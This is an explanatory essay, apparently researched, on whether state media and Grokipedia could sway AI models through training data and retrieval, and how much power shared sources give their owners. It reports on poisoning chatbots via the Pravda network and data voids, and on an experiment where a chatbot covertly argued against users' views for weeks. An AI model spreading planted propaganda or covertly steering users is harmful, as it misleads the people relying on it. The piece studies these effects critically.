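The sixth study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Across 4,941 questions, models' answers tended to be more favourable to a government in its national language than in English if the country had little press freedom. This is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways. Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media is the one that best fits all six.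 They also think the influence has so far been unintentional, because the Chinese government wrote these articles for people to read.

The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, has since repeated the main audits on current models, and the results are on Waight and colleagues' companion website. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89. Every current model he tested still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The new models also completed far more of the state media phrases, although larger models memorise more text of every kind. DeepSeek V4 Pro was strongly favourable in both languages. Its maker is a Chinese company subject to Chinese regulation, so the government has more direct ways to influence the model.

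### Who remains in the web crawls

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extended the search beyond China. They extracted 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb, a family of open training corpora. They counted independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, along with outlets whose content a government controls. In English, the share of state-media pages from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

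State media of all kinds fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages over the same period, so controlled outlets' share of all English pages hardly grew, from about 0.14% (0.39 × 0.36%) to 0.18% (0.93 × 0.19%). The last jump in their share of state media pages, from late 2024, came mainly from publishers telling AI companies' software not to collect their pages. Independent outlets' pages fell several-fold, while controlled outlets mostly stayed. Li and colleagues applied 2025 labels to every year, and those labels count Voice of America's parent agency as controlled. With 2022 labels, the controlled share of state media pages rises from 33% to 82%.

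A government can supply a much larger share of the text in a language with few websites. State media make up 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, compared with 1.0% of the Russian pages and 0.2% of the Chinese ones.

Li and colleagues also tested what happens when a model retrieves such articles. They used 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea, and asked four models which country each territory belongs to. When a model could retrieve only state media from the country whose language the question was in, its answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest with articles in English, which governments write for foreigners. When the model could retrieve state media from all the claimants, its answers agreed more across languages. An owner's text should therefore have the most influence when the model finds no other sources.

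The researchers also report that state media made answers less factual in 8 of 16 comparisons, while retrieving Wikipedia made them more factual in 7 of 8. But they measured factuality by agreement with Wikipedia, which favors Wikipedia. The newest models tested were GPT-4o and others of its generation, so current models may weigh sources differently.

### Did the Pravda network flood the chatbots?

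Unlike the Chinese articles, the Pravda network seems to have few human readers. It consists of well over a hundred websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages, and it put out more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model for European languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, concluded that the network only copies Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, as reported in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard also accused the network of "deliberately infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots, as quoted in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). When NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, about a third of their answers repeated the network's false claims.

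*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply in Harvard's Misinformation Review, disputes both the figure and the explanation. It criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for mixing claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as disinformation. The researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025, repeating them from two countries to get 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with some caution. Almost all the Pravda citations came in answers to very specific questions on subjects that few reliable sources had covered, such as alleged biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers call this gap a data void, and conclude that chatbots cite Pravda because little else is available, not because anyone has groomed them.

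These two explanations are compatible. An operator who wanted to influence chatbots would do best on subjects that nobody else covers, and could create such a subject by inventing an event. Citations would then cluster on obscure claims whether or not the publisher had planned it. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids for this reason. A chatbot's answers can't show what the publisher intended, so determining intent requires evidence about the publisher.

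Some evidence of that kind exists for another Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which is under sanctions. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) summarises a report Miller co-wrote for the think tank Demos, in which 16.6% of 3,000 answers from five models served the operation's aims. The operation's material appeared on many sites that seemed to support each other, with invented chains of attribution. Miller also notes that 98% of the pages his team audited placed no limits on AI companies' software collecting their text. That is weaker evidence of a plan, since a publisher who has never thought about AI might also set no limits.

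The results of such tests depend heavily on the questions. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran that NewsGuard had investigated. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than ordinary search results did. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, such as Russia's supposed capture of a Ukrainian village called Volnoye. In that test, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated the contested claim in about 70% of 128 answers. Many of those answers named the source or added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers and Mistral in about 34%.

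NPR also reports on a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. GDI's results are consistent with this. GDI also tried keeping 191 suspect sites out of Claude's search results. The sites almost disappeared from the results, but the number of answers agreeing with the false claims hardly changed (10 and 13 out of 34). The sample is too small to be conclusive, but one possible reason is that the same claims were also available elsewhere.

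The chatbots in NPR's and GDI's tests could search the web, so the results are evidence about retrieval. They can't show that Pravda's articles changed what any model learned in training, although the network's critics often accuse it of influencing both retrieval and training.

Influencing a model may not require a large amount of text. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small amount of politically biased material in post-training shifted a model's positions, and Waight and colleagues point to a growing body of research on planted text. But an outside publisher normally has no access to another company's post-training, and its pages compete with the rest of the web.

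### Do AI systems favour AI-written text?

If search systems and language models favour text written by a model, Grokipedia would have an advantage over Wikipedia regardless of its entries' content. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) tested this by asking models to choose between two descriptions of the same thing, one by a person and one by a model. The final version covered 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The five models tested chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, depending on the model, while human judges chose them 36% of the time.

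Grok's text might still do badly with other companies' models if each model favoured only its own writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested this by reanalysing 21,828 of the original choices, adjusting for how attractive each model's descriptions were and how readily each model chose AI text. Models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than other models' text (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The preference for AI writing seems to be shared, so ChatGPT might well favour an entry by Grok, though Grok was not one of the five models.

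Many choices also depended on the order of the descriptions. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, and in the tests that recorded this effect, a model typically chose the first text both times, or the second both times, for about 40% of the items. Because each text appeared once in each position, these choices pulled the results towards 50% and can't have created the preference for AI text.

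Models don't prefer AI-written text in every kind of writing. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that models judging summaries preferred those written by models. But in *The human-authorship halo* (2025), models comparing literary passages chose the AI-written one 50.5% of the time when they had no information about the author. They chose it 37.4% of the time when it was correctly labeled as AI-written, and 61.2% when it was labeled as human-written. If the same holds for factual text, a visible label could reduce an AI-written encyclopedia's advantage.

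A page has to get through a search system before any chatbot can choose it. Many such systems convert the question and each page into lists of numbers and rank the pages by how well the lists match. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 of these systems on 14 collections in which every human passage had an AI-written counterpart with the same meaning. They scored each system's top five results as

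human share − AI share

with more weight on the higher positions, so a negative score means that AI text did better. The five systems whose developers had trained them on examples of relevant and irrelevant passages favoured AI text in nearly every collection. The other eight gave mixed results.

Huang and colleagues then trained three of those eight on the same kind of examples, and all three shifted towards AI text. On one collection, one of them went from a clear preference for human writing (+0.280) to almost none (+0.012). This is probably because passages people mark as relevant tend to be smoother and more predictable than the rest, as do AI-written passages, so the system learns to score smooth passages higher as well as relevant ones.

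Today's products may not behave this way. Żatuchin reanalysed choices made by models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 era and did not repeat the test on newer ones. Huang and colleagues tested research systems, whereas Google also has policies against mass-produced pages. Grokipedia fell in Google's rankings in early 2026, so any preference for AI text isn't enough to keep a site near the top.

### What carries over to a private encyclopedia

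Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence on a model when it publishes a lot of one kind of content, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country. They apply this to institutions other than governments, and their smaller study of official vaccination schedules in more than 59 countries suggests that public health bodies can influence models too.

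Grokipedia has a large volume of text for a single publisher. If its six million entries averaged 4,000 words, which is a guess, they would contain 24 billion words, or about 31 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models learn from. The English FineWeb dataset has more than 15 trillion tokens, so Grokipedia would add about 0.2%, which is close to state media's share of English pages. However, much of Grokipedia's text would repeat Wikipedia, and the repeated text would add few new opinions to a model already trained on Wikipedia.

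A publisher's share of the text on a subject matters more than its share of the whole corpus. State-coordinated writing made up less than 2% of the Chinese documents but nearly a quarter of those on some political subjects. As with citations, Grokipedia would therefore be most likely to influence models on obscure subjects.

An encyclopedia written by one model can easily keep its wording consistent, repeating the same phrase in thousands of entries. Copying by other sites would strengthen the effect, as it did for China's scripted news. A corpus can also contain the same page more than once, depending on how developers assemble it. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each web crawl but not between crawls, and the 118 million state-media articles shrink to 58 million when each is counted only once. A Grokipedia entry that stays online for years could also enter a corpus many times.

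The language condition works against Grokipedia because Grokipedia competes in English, where training text is most plentiful. The evidence on English corpora is also only correlational. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared three open models with their training texts. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the texts correlated with those in the models' answers at 0.88. The texts included between 1.7 and 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, which gives some support to Musk's complaint that models learn a left-wing slant from their data. But corpora assembled by different teams contained very similar positions, so adding one encyclopedia would probably not change a model's general politics.

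Licences could limit the use of Grokipedia's text, but not uniformly. Entries adapted from Wikipedia keep Wikipedia's licence. For entries that Grok rewrote and that carry no Wikipedia licence notice, a careful developer would have to check xAI's own terms. Whether developers can collect the text may matter as much as whether they have permission to use it. Independent news publishers lost ground to state-controlled ones in the web crawls largely because they withdrew their own pages. An encyclopedia that stayed open to collection while newspapers closed their sites would gain ground in the same way, even if it published nothing new.

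Developers can also exclude a publisher from their training data. TildeOpen's developers filtered out websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. Grokipedia would be easier to exclude than Pravda because it has one web address instead of many, but filtering by address would not catch copies on other sites.

None of these studies tested Grokipedia's text, so they do not show that it has changed another company's trained model. The version of English FineWeb that Li and colleagues examined ends in mid-2025, before Grokipedia existed, and the models in Waight and colleagues' original audits are even older. The case for such an effect currently rests on the analogy with state media.

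Waight and colleagues' methods could directly test whether Grokipedia shapes AI models its publisher does not own. Researchers could give current commercial models the first half of distinctive sentences from entries that Grok rewrote, and do the same with sentences published after the models' training ended. If the models completed the Grokipedia sentences with the original wording clearly more often, that would suggest the text was in their training data. To measure its effect, researchers could train one copy of an open model on Grokipedia's entries about Musk's companies and another on Wikipedia's articles about the same companies, then ask both the same questions.

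## How much power over opinion does a shared source give its owner?

An owner's text can reach many people without changing what they believe. Economists have calculated the most an owner could sway an election, and experimenters have measured how much slanted news, feeds and chatbots change opinions. The calculated maximum is large for anyone who controls a major channel, but most effects measured in ordinary use are small.

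### An upper limit on influence

Prat (2018), in *Media Power*, defines a media owner's power as the ability to get voters to elect a candidate they would have rejected after unbiased reporting. Readers' reactions to a slant are hard to predict, so Prat calculates an upper limit on this power by assuming that the owner cares only about getting one candidate elected and that readers don't switch to another source.

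The basic measure is attention share. If a voter follows four news sources, each has a quarter of her attention. An owner's attention share, *a*, is the average across all voters of the share that goes to that owner's outlets. The simplest version of the calculation, from Prat's 2015 draft, has four steps:

1. Candidate B is better than candidate A, and a fraction σ (sigma) of the true news items favour B. Each voter remembers one item and votes accordingly. After honest reporting, B would therefore get σ of the vote and lead by 2σ − 1.
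2. The owner wants A to win and publishes only items that favour A. A voter now chooses B only if the item she remembers came from somebody else's outlet, which has probability 1 − *a*, and also favours B. B's share of the vote falls to (1 − *a*)σ.
3. A wins if that share is below one half, which means that σ is below 1 / (2(1 − *a*)).
4. Putting this value of σ into 2σ − 1 gives the largest honest lead that the owner can overturn:

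power = *a* / (1 − *a*)

An owner with half of all attention could decide any election. The upper limit on an owner's power is higher if voters differ in how much news they remember. Allowing for these differences roughly doubled the limit for American owners in 2012 but hardly changed their ranking.

Prat estimated from a survey of about 3,000 Americans that News Corp, which owned Fox News and the Wall Street Journal, could have overturned an election lead of at most 22 percentage points in 2012. Comcast's figure was 15 points and Time Warner's was 12. The New York Times came tenth, because most people got their news mainly from television. According to Columbia Business School's *Who Controls Votes*, Prat and Patrick Kennedy later found that at least one organisation had an attention share of 8% or more in each of 36 countries.

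Nobody has published attention shares for Grokipedia or for chatbots that cite it, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose the average voter gets 10% of her political news from one widely used chatbot. The chatbot's owner could overturn a lead of 0.10 / 0.90, or about 11 points. Suppose also that the chatbot cites an encyclopedia in 2% of its answers, close to the highest rate anyone has reported for Grokipedia. Even if those answers came entirely from the encyclopedia, its attention share through the chatbot would be 0.10 × 0.02, or 0.2%, and the encyclopedia's owner could overturn a lead of only 0.2 points. Direct visits would add to this, as would anything the chatbot had learned from the encyclopedia in training.

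The index adds together all of an owner's outlets. Musk also controls X and Grok, which probably get far more public attention than Grokipedia, so Grokipedia would account for a small part of his total.

### Why a sole source matters more than a popular one

Two outlets with equal audiences can have very different power. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, Prat imagines a country of 20 million people with two television channels, each watched by 10 million. The first channel's viewers have no other source of news. Half of the second channel's viewers also read a newspaper, and the other half use three other sources.

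The first channel's attention share is 50%, because half the country gives it undivided attention. The second channel's is 0.25 × ½ + 0.25 × ¼, or about 19%. The two channels have the same ratings, but by Prat's formula the first channel's owner could decide any election, while the second's could overturn a lead of 23 points.

Prat found that poorer and less educated people tend to rely on fewer sources, which puts them at greater risk of manipulation. Someone who gets all her information from one chatbot is in the same position as the first channel's viewers, no matter how many links appear under its answers.

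Attention is harder to measure when one source passes on another's material. Prat counted Google News as a separate source even though it displays other outlets' stories, and acknowledged that this might understate those outlets' power. Likewise, a person who consults three chatbots appears to have three sources but has only one if all three retrieved the same Grokipedia entry.

### When several systems copy one source

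Asking a second chatbot is a useful check only if it is unlikely to make the same mistake as the first. If five systems each err independently in 10% of cases, all five are wrong in 0.1⁵ of cases, or one in 100,000. If all five copy one source that errs in 10% of cases, all five are wrong in one case in ten. Each system is as accurate as before, but, as with circular sourcing, their agreement is no extra evidence that an answer is correct.

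Even occasional copying has a large effect. Suppose the five systems rely on the same encyclopedia for 2% of questions and work independently on the rest. The chance that all five are wrong is then

0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.002

or about once in 500, which is 200 times as often as with full independence.

Computer scientists call the use of one algorithm for many separate decisions "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of planting a single crop. Different companies' models already share many errors, even without drawing on a common encyclopedia. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. More accurate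 models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such findings depend on how often one expects independent models to agree. If one wrong option is more plausible than the others, for example, two unrelated models would agree more than a third of the time. The 60% figure may therefore overstate how much the models have in common.

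The overlap is much greater between copies of one model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had groups of ten identical models forecast the answers to 50 questions. If ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, *N* forecasters are worth

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The measured correlation was 0.68, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and the group did no better than one model working alone. The figure suggests how little independent checking Grok adds when it reviews its own entries.

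A shared source can still improve accuracy. Suppose an encyclopedia errs in 2% of cases, and five systems that don't use it err independently in 10%. If the systems copied the encyclopedia instead, someone who asks only one of them would get a wrong answer 2% of the time rather than 10%. But someone who asks all five and goes with the majority is better off if they work independently, because at least three of the five will be wrong in only 0.9% of cases. Most people presumably ask one system, so a good shared source would help them.

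Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, make a broader defence, mainly using the example of employers ranking job candidates. They point out that separate decision-makers also share biases, so the realistic alternative to monoculture is never full independence. In their simulations, employers who all used one algorithm's estimate hired worse candidates than employers with independent estimates, but employers who shared an average of those independent estimates did best. An encyclopedia that combined many people's knowledge would resemble the shared average. One that filtered everything through a single model's judgement would be closer to the single estimate, though Grok does draw on many sources.

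They also say that discrimination may be easier to detect when one algorithm makes all the decisions. The same could hold for errors in a shared encyclopedia, provided its owner corrects them. The objection they find most persuasive is that if every employer follows the same ranking, nobody discovers the good candidates it misses. Similarly, a subject left out of a shared encyclopedia could disappear from every system that depends on it.

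The discussion so far assumes that errors are accidental. But even an encyclopedia with a very low average error rate could spread its owner's slant on one company to every AI system that draws on it.

### Television, newspapers and X

Prat's upper limit assumes that every voter is naive, meaning that she takes slanted news at face value. If only a fraction *n* of voters are naive, the owner's power falls to

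*na* / (1 − *na*)

Researchers can estimate *n* from what happened when a slanted source became available. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) used the uneven spread of Fox News, which cable companies introduced between 1996 and 2000 in places with 35% of the American population. Prat reports that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in those places than elsewhere. From the 0.7-point figure, he calculates that about 8.5% of voters are naive. But he had to combine the channel's effect in 2000 with its attention share in 2012. If its share was smaller in 2000, more voters must have been naive.

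Martin and Yurukoglu found a much larger effect. They relied on people watching a channel more when it happens to have a low number on their cable system. In a 2014 draft that Prat cites, four extra minutes of Fox News a week made a viewer 0.9 percentage points more likely to vote Republican. This would let Fox overturn a lead of up to 8.7 points. Prat infers in a separate draft that over 80% of voters are naive, but the formula in that draft gives about 49%.

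The estimate an analyst chooses therefore changes the answer about sixfold. Applied to the invented attention shares above, the three assumptions give these maximum leads:

| Share of voters who are naive | Chatbot with 10% of attention | Encyclopedia with 0.2% of attention |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (upper limit) | 11.1 points | 0.20 points |
| 49% (Martin and Yurukoglu) | 5.2 points | 0.10 points |
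| 8.5% (DellaVigna and Kaplan) | 0.9 points | 0.02 points |

Newspapers seem to have less effect on votes. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson studied the opening and closing of partisan American newspapers from 1869 to 2004 and ruled out even moderate effects on the parties' vote shares. Other research that Prat cites suggests that readers give less weight to a newspaper's endorsement when they can predict it. An encyclopedia's readers may be less wary because they don't expect it to take sides.

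The best evidence about a platform that Musk controls comes from a field experiment on X in the summer of 2023, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). Active American users were paid to spend seven weeks on either the ranked feed or the chronological one, chosen at random, and 4,965 completed the study. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed moved views on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching also made them 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. It did not change their party loyalties or their feelings towards the other party.

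The ranked feed was about 20% more likely than the chronological one to show a conservative post and 58% less likely to show a post from a news organisation. However, earlier research found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Musk bought the platform, so the tilt doesn't prove that he asked for it.

People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not move back to the left. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after the ranking was turned off. Or the minority who had chosen the chronological feed may have been different in some unmeasured way. An encyclopedia has no equivalent of following an account, so a reader who looks up one slanted entry won't automatically receive more.

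### AI-written summaries

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an AI encyclopedia against Wikipedia. Its 1,912 American participants read summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and of 1968 student protests that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. Some read text from Wikipedia. Others read text by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to write as a historian or as someone with liberal or conservative opinions. All the summaries were factually accurate.

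Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. Those who read the ordinary GPT-4o text were 0.14 standard deviations more liberal than those who read Wikipedia, enough to move a person from the middle of the range past about 6% of the population. The deliberately liberal text moved readers 0.28 standard deviations to the left, and the conservative text moved them 0.13 to the right. The liberal text affected readers across the political spectrum, but the conservative text had a clear effect only on people who were already conservative.

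This means a summary can shift opinion by its emphasis alone, even when all its facts are correct. But the researchers asked for opinions immediately after the reading, so the effects may have faded within days. Karell says in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that the effects are modest but "could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts.

No published experiment appears to have compared readers of Grokipedia with readers of Wikipedia. Shu and colleagues mention Grokipedia as a reason for their study but did not test it, and Vlahos and colleagues note that research on the site has mainly compared its text with Wikipedia's. Such an experiment would be feasible. If Grokipedia's entries had as large an effect as GPT-4o's ordinary summaries, about 800 readers of each encyclopedia would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting it. They could ask for opinions again a month later,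 and hide the sites' names from half the readers to see how much the brand matters.

People also read AI-written summaries above their search results. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search pages on four disputed health topics. Compared with a page that had no summary, a summary stressing benefits or harms moved attitudes in that direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Support for related policies moved less, and only the summaries stressing harms clearly affected it. Summaries stressing benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the topic or who trusted AI. This fits the concern about obscure subjects, where readers have little knowledge to check an entry against.

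### Slanted conversations

Unlike an encyclopedia entry, a chatbot can answer a user's objections. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, by Fisher, Feng and colleagues, reports two experiments in which people talked freely with a liberal, conservative or neutral model while forming opinions and making political decisions. The biased models influenced the participants.

Warning people that an AI model is biased makes it somewhat less persuasive, but it can still change their minds considerably. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 Americans about an economic misconception that each of them held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. When the researchers first told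 participants that the model was biased against their party, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. Participants who received the warning also argued more.

ChatGPT's arguments supported a view that most economists hold, so a warning might be more effective against weaker arguments. Many visitors to Grokipedia know that Musk controls it and may discount what they read. Someone who gets the same claim from another company's chatbot has less reason to doubt it.

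These experiments guarantee that the conversation takes place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when it has to arise naturally. They built a chatbot service, gave people four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot looked for natural opportunities to argue against the user's own position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

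The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote, those shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point estimate has a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the covert campaign may have had no effect.

The main obstacle was that the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up a basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had heard anything about it from their chatbot. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, which raised the figure to 60%. If the covert messages affected only the people who saw them, the effect on those people was about 0.034 / 0.60, or 0.06 standard deviations, which is still small. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time. This counts against Karell's suggestion,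 but few participants saw the message often enough for a fair test.

Persuasion can last for weeks. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

A person who opens an encyclopedia entry on basic income has already chosen the topic, so the encyclopedia's owner doesn't need to steer a conversation toward it, as the covert chatbot does. But the owner can reach only people who look the topic up.

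### The sceptical case

Most people will probably never open a Grokipedia entry on a subject where the owner's slant would matter. A few weeks after the launch, Gildersleve found that its articles barely appeared on the first page of Google's results, and argued that people were unlikely to see them unless they went looking. Tech Policy Press' *Grokipedia Won't Destroy Knowledge, But It Might Divide Us More* compares the site to Conservapedia, which the conservative activist Andrew Schlafly founded in 2006 and which never seriously challenged Wikipedia. People who seek out such a site may already agree with it, so it has fewer minds to change. Shu and colleagues found that their conservative summaries mainly moved conservatives, which suggests that the site could still strengthen its readers' views.

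Competing sources also limit an owner's power. In Prat's formula, that power falls as voters divide their attention among more outlets, and opposing owners partly offset each other's influence. Prat notes that adding a right-wing source to a mostly left-leaning set may leave voters better informed. Musk could reasonably cite this in Grokipedia's favour, provided that people also read other sources.

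These arguments are persuasive for elections and well-known political questions, where Grokipedia's share of attention is small and readers have plenty of other information. They are weaker for obscure subjects on which chatbots have few other pages to cite. An entry on a little-known critic of Musk could get nearly all the attention on that subject and ruin the critic's reputation, even if it had no effect on elections.

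## Which arrangements have restrained owners?

Some owners have accepted or inherited internal restraints, such as independent directors, committees and trusts. These bodies were most effective when an owner needed their consent for a formal step, such as transferring a newspaper's title, and less effective when an owner pressed an editor to leave. No such body at an AI company is known to have specific authority over system prompts or source lists.

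### Harold Evans and the directors of The Times

Rupert Murdoch already owned two British newspapers when he bought The Times and The Sunday Times in 1981. The government approved the purchase without a full competition inquiry but set eight conditions. The papers' holding company had to have six independent national directors, up from four, and Murdoch needed a majority of them to appoint or dismiss an editor. The conditions also covered editorial control over journalists and political comment, according to UK Parliament's *Media Update* (2022). Times Newspapers (1981) announced that Murdoch had given his undertakings to a vetting committee that included Harold Evans, then editor of The Sunday Times.

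Evans moved to The Times, where circulation rose 6.7%, and Murdoch forced him out after a year, according to Time's *Evans is out in London*. According to the London Review of Books' *Cross Words*, the deputy editor, Charles Douglas-Home, and the managing editor offered their resignations early in 1982, but the chairman refused them, asked for Evans's instead, and named Douglas-Home as Evans's successor. Evans stayed in his office for several days and contacted some of the national directors, as NZPA's *'Times' editor seeks directors meeting* reported, but by 15 March he had resigned. Because he resigned, the directors had a successor to approve but no dismissal to vote on.

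In the House of Commons, an MP called this constructive dismissal, meaning the employer had made the job impossible to keep. John Biffen, the trade secretary, answered that an editor who believed this was happening "was under no obligation to resign" (Hansard, 1982). Astor (1982), in *Owners and Editors*, also wondered why Evans had not appealed to the directors. It's a fair question, but even if Evans had won their vote, he would still have had to work for Murdoch, with a deputy who had tried to quit.

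The two men still disagreed thirty years later. Murdoch told the Leveson inquiry into the British press that he had removed Evans because of "an insurrection in the staff" and had never tried to influence the paper's line. Ponsford (2012) reports in *Sir Harold Evans* that Evans flatly contradicted him. The two attempted resignations suggest that the staff's discontent was real, in which case Murdoch could have put a case for removing Evans to the directors.

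The same MP mentioned an earlier breach, in which Murdoch transferred ownership of the newspapers' titles and then had to reverse the transfer. The conditions worked better in that case, probably because a transfer is documented and can be undone.

Rupert Murdoch's undertakings to protect editorial independence at The Times and The Sunday Times lasted 41 years in one form or another. The government replaced them with looser undertakings in 2019, and in February 2022 it granted the full release that Murdoch's company had requested in 2021. Press Gazette reported that the company proposed a committee of at least three members to monitor and mediate disputes about independence. The law no longer required the six independent directors.

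### The Wall Street Journal's special committee

The Bancroft family, which had controlled the Wall Street Journal's publisher for a century, made a special committee a condition of selling to Murdoch in 2007. The committee's main power was a veto over hiring and firing the top editors, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Its charter also gave it a right of access to "all books, records, facilities, and personnel", a passage two senators quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Boxer, Rockefeller Call for Answers from Dow Jones Editorial Oversight Committee*.

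The first test came within months and closely resembled Evans's case. According to Talking Biz News (2008), Robert Thomson, the former Times editor whom Murdoch had made the Journal's publisher, and Les Hinton, the chief executive, told the managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, that they would prefer an editor they had chosen. Brauchli resigned in April 2008 in return for a payment. Talking Biz News reported that the committee found out afterwards and complained that this "failed to meet the letter and the spirit of the agreement". Columbia Journalism Review noted that the agreement had not explicitly provided for an editor who left voluntarily with a payment.

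The committee then approved Thomson as Brauchli's replacement. It called the process "unacceptable" but concluded that editorial integrity had played no part, and Hinton apologised, according to WARC. The committee may have been right about integrity, but the paper was also putting much more politics on its front page, and a veto over appointments gave the committee no say in that.

In July 2011 Hinton resigned over phone hacking at Murdoch's British papers, where he had been chairman. The Associated Press (2011) reported that the committee said it had found no evidence of hacking or other wrongdoing at the Journal. The senators were surprised that the committee's statement seemed to rule out further investigation, since the committee had unusual access.

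### Reuters and the Guardian

A separate company holds a special share to safeguard the news agency Reuters. That company's directors, known as trustees, protect the Trust Principles, which require independence and freedom from bias. According to Thomson Reuters, the share carries extra votes if anyone seeks control of the parent company, which also needs the trustees' consent before selling the news business.

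The biggest test was the merger with the Thomson Corporation in 2008. The principles say Reuters must never pass into the hands of any one interest, and a rule limited each shareholder to 15%. The trustees waived the limit for the Thomson family's holding company, which ended up with about 53% of the merged business. They judged that the family would respect the principles, and Reuters gained a wealthier parent. The trustees were free to do this, but as a result their share did not prevent a single family from taking control.

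The trustees have little power over daily journalism. Their chairman, Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, a former Danish foreign minister, said in The Baron's *Trust Principles 'alive and well and kicking'* (2014) that they were not a committee that judged complaints and lacked the powers to get "strong and tough" with management. In The Baron's *Principles and power*, a chairman who is asked about blocking a takeover or sale holds up a pamphlet and insists, "We do have a power."

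The Guardian dealt with owner influence by removing its proprietor. In 1936 John Scott transferred his family's ownership to what became the Scott Trust, which appoints the editor and tells each new one to carry on "as heretofore". No shareholder can collect dividends or sell the paper. However, the trust is itself an owner, and its board chooses its own members. In December 2024 journalists went on strike against its plan to sell The Observer, the Guardian's Sunday sister paper, to the start-up Tortoise Media, but the trust approved the sale anyway. The dispute was about money and jobs rather than editorial slant, but it showed that nobody inside the organisation could overrule the trust.

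### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up its Oversight Board in 2020 to hear appeals of its decisions to remove or keep posts. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes. The company chose the board's first co-chairs, helped choose the other early members, and funds the board through an irrevocable trust, initially with $130 million. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but it only has to reply to the board's recommendations on general policy.

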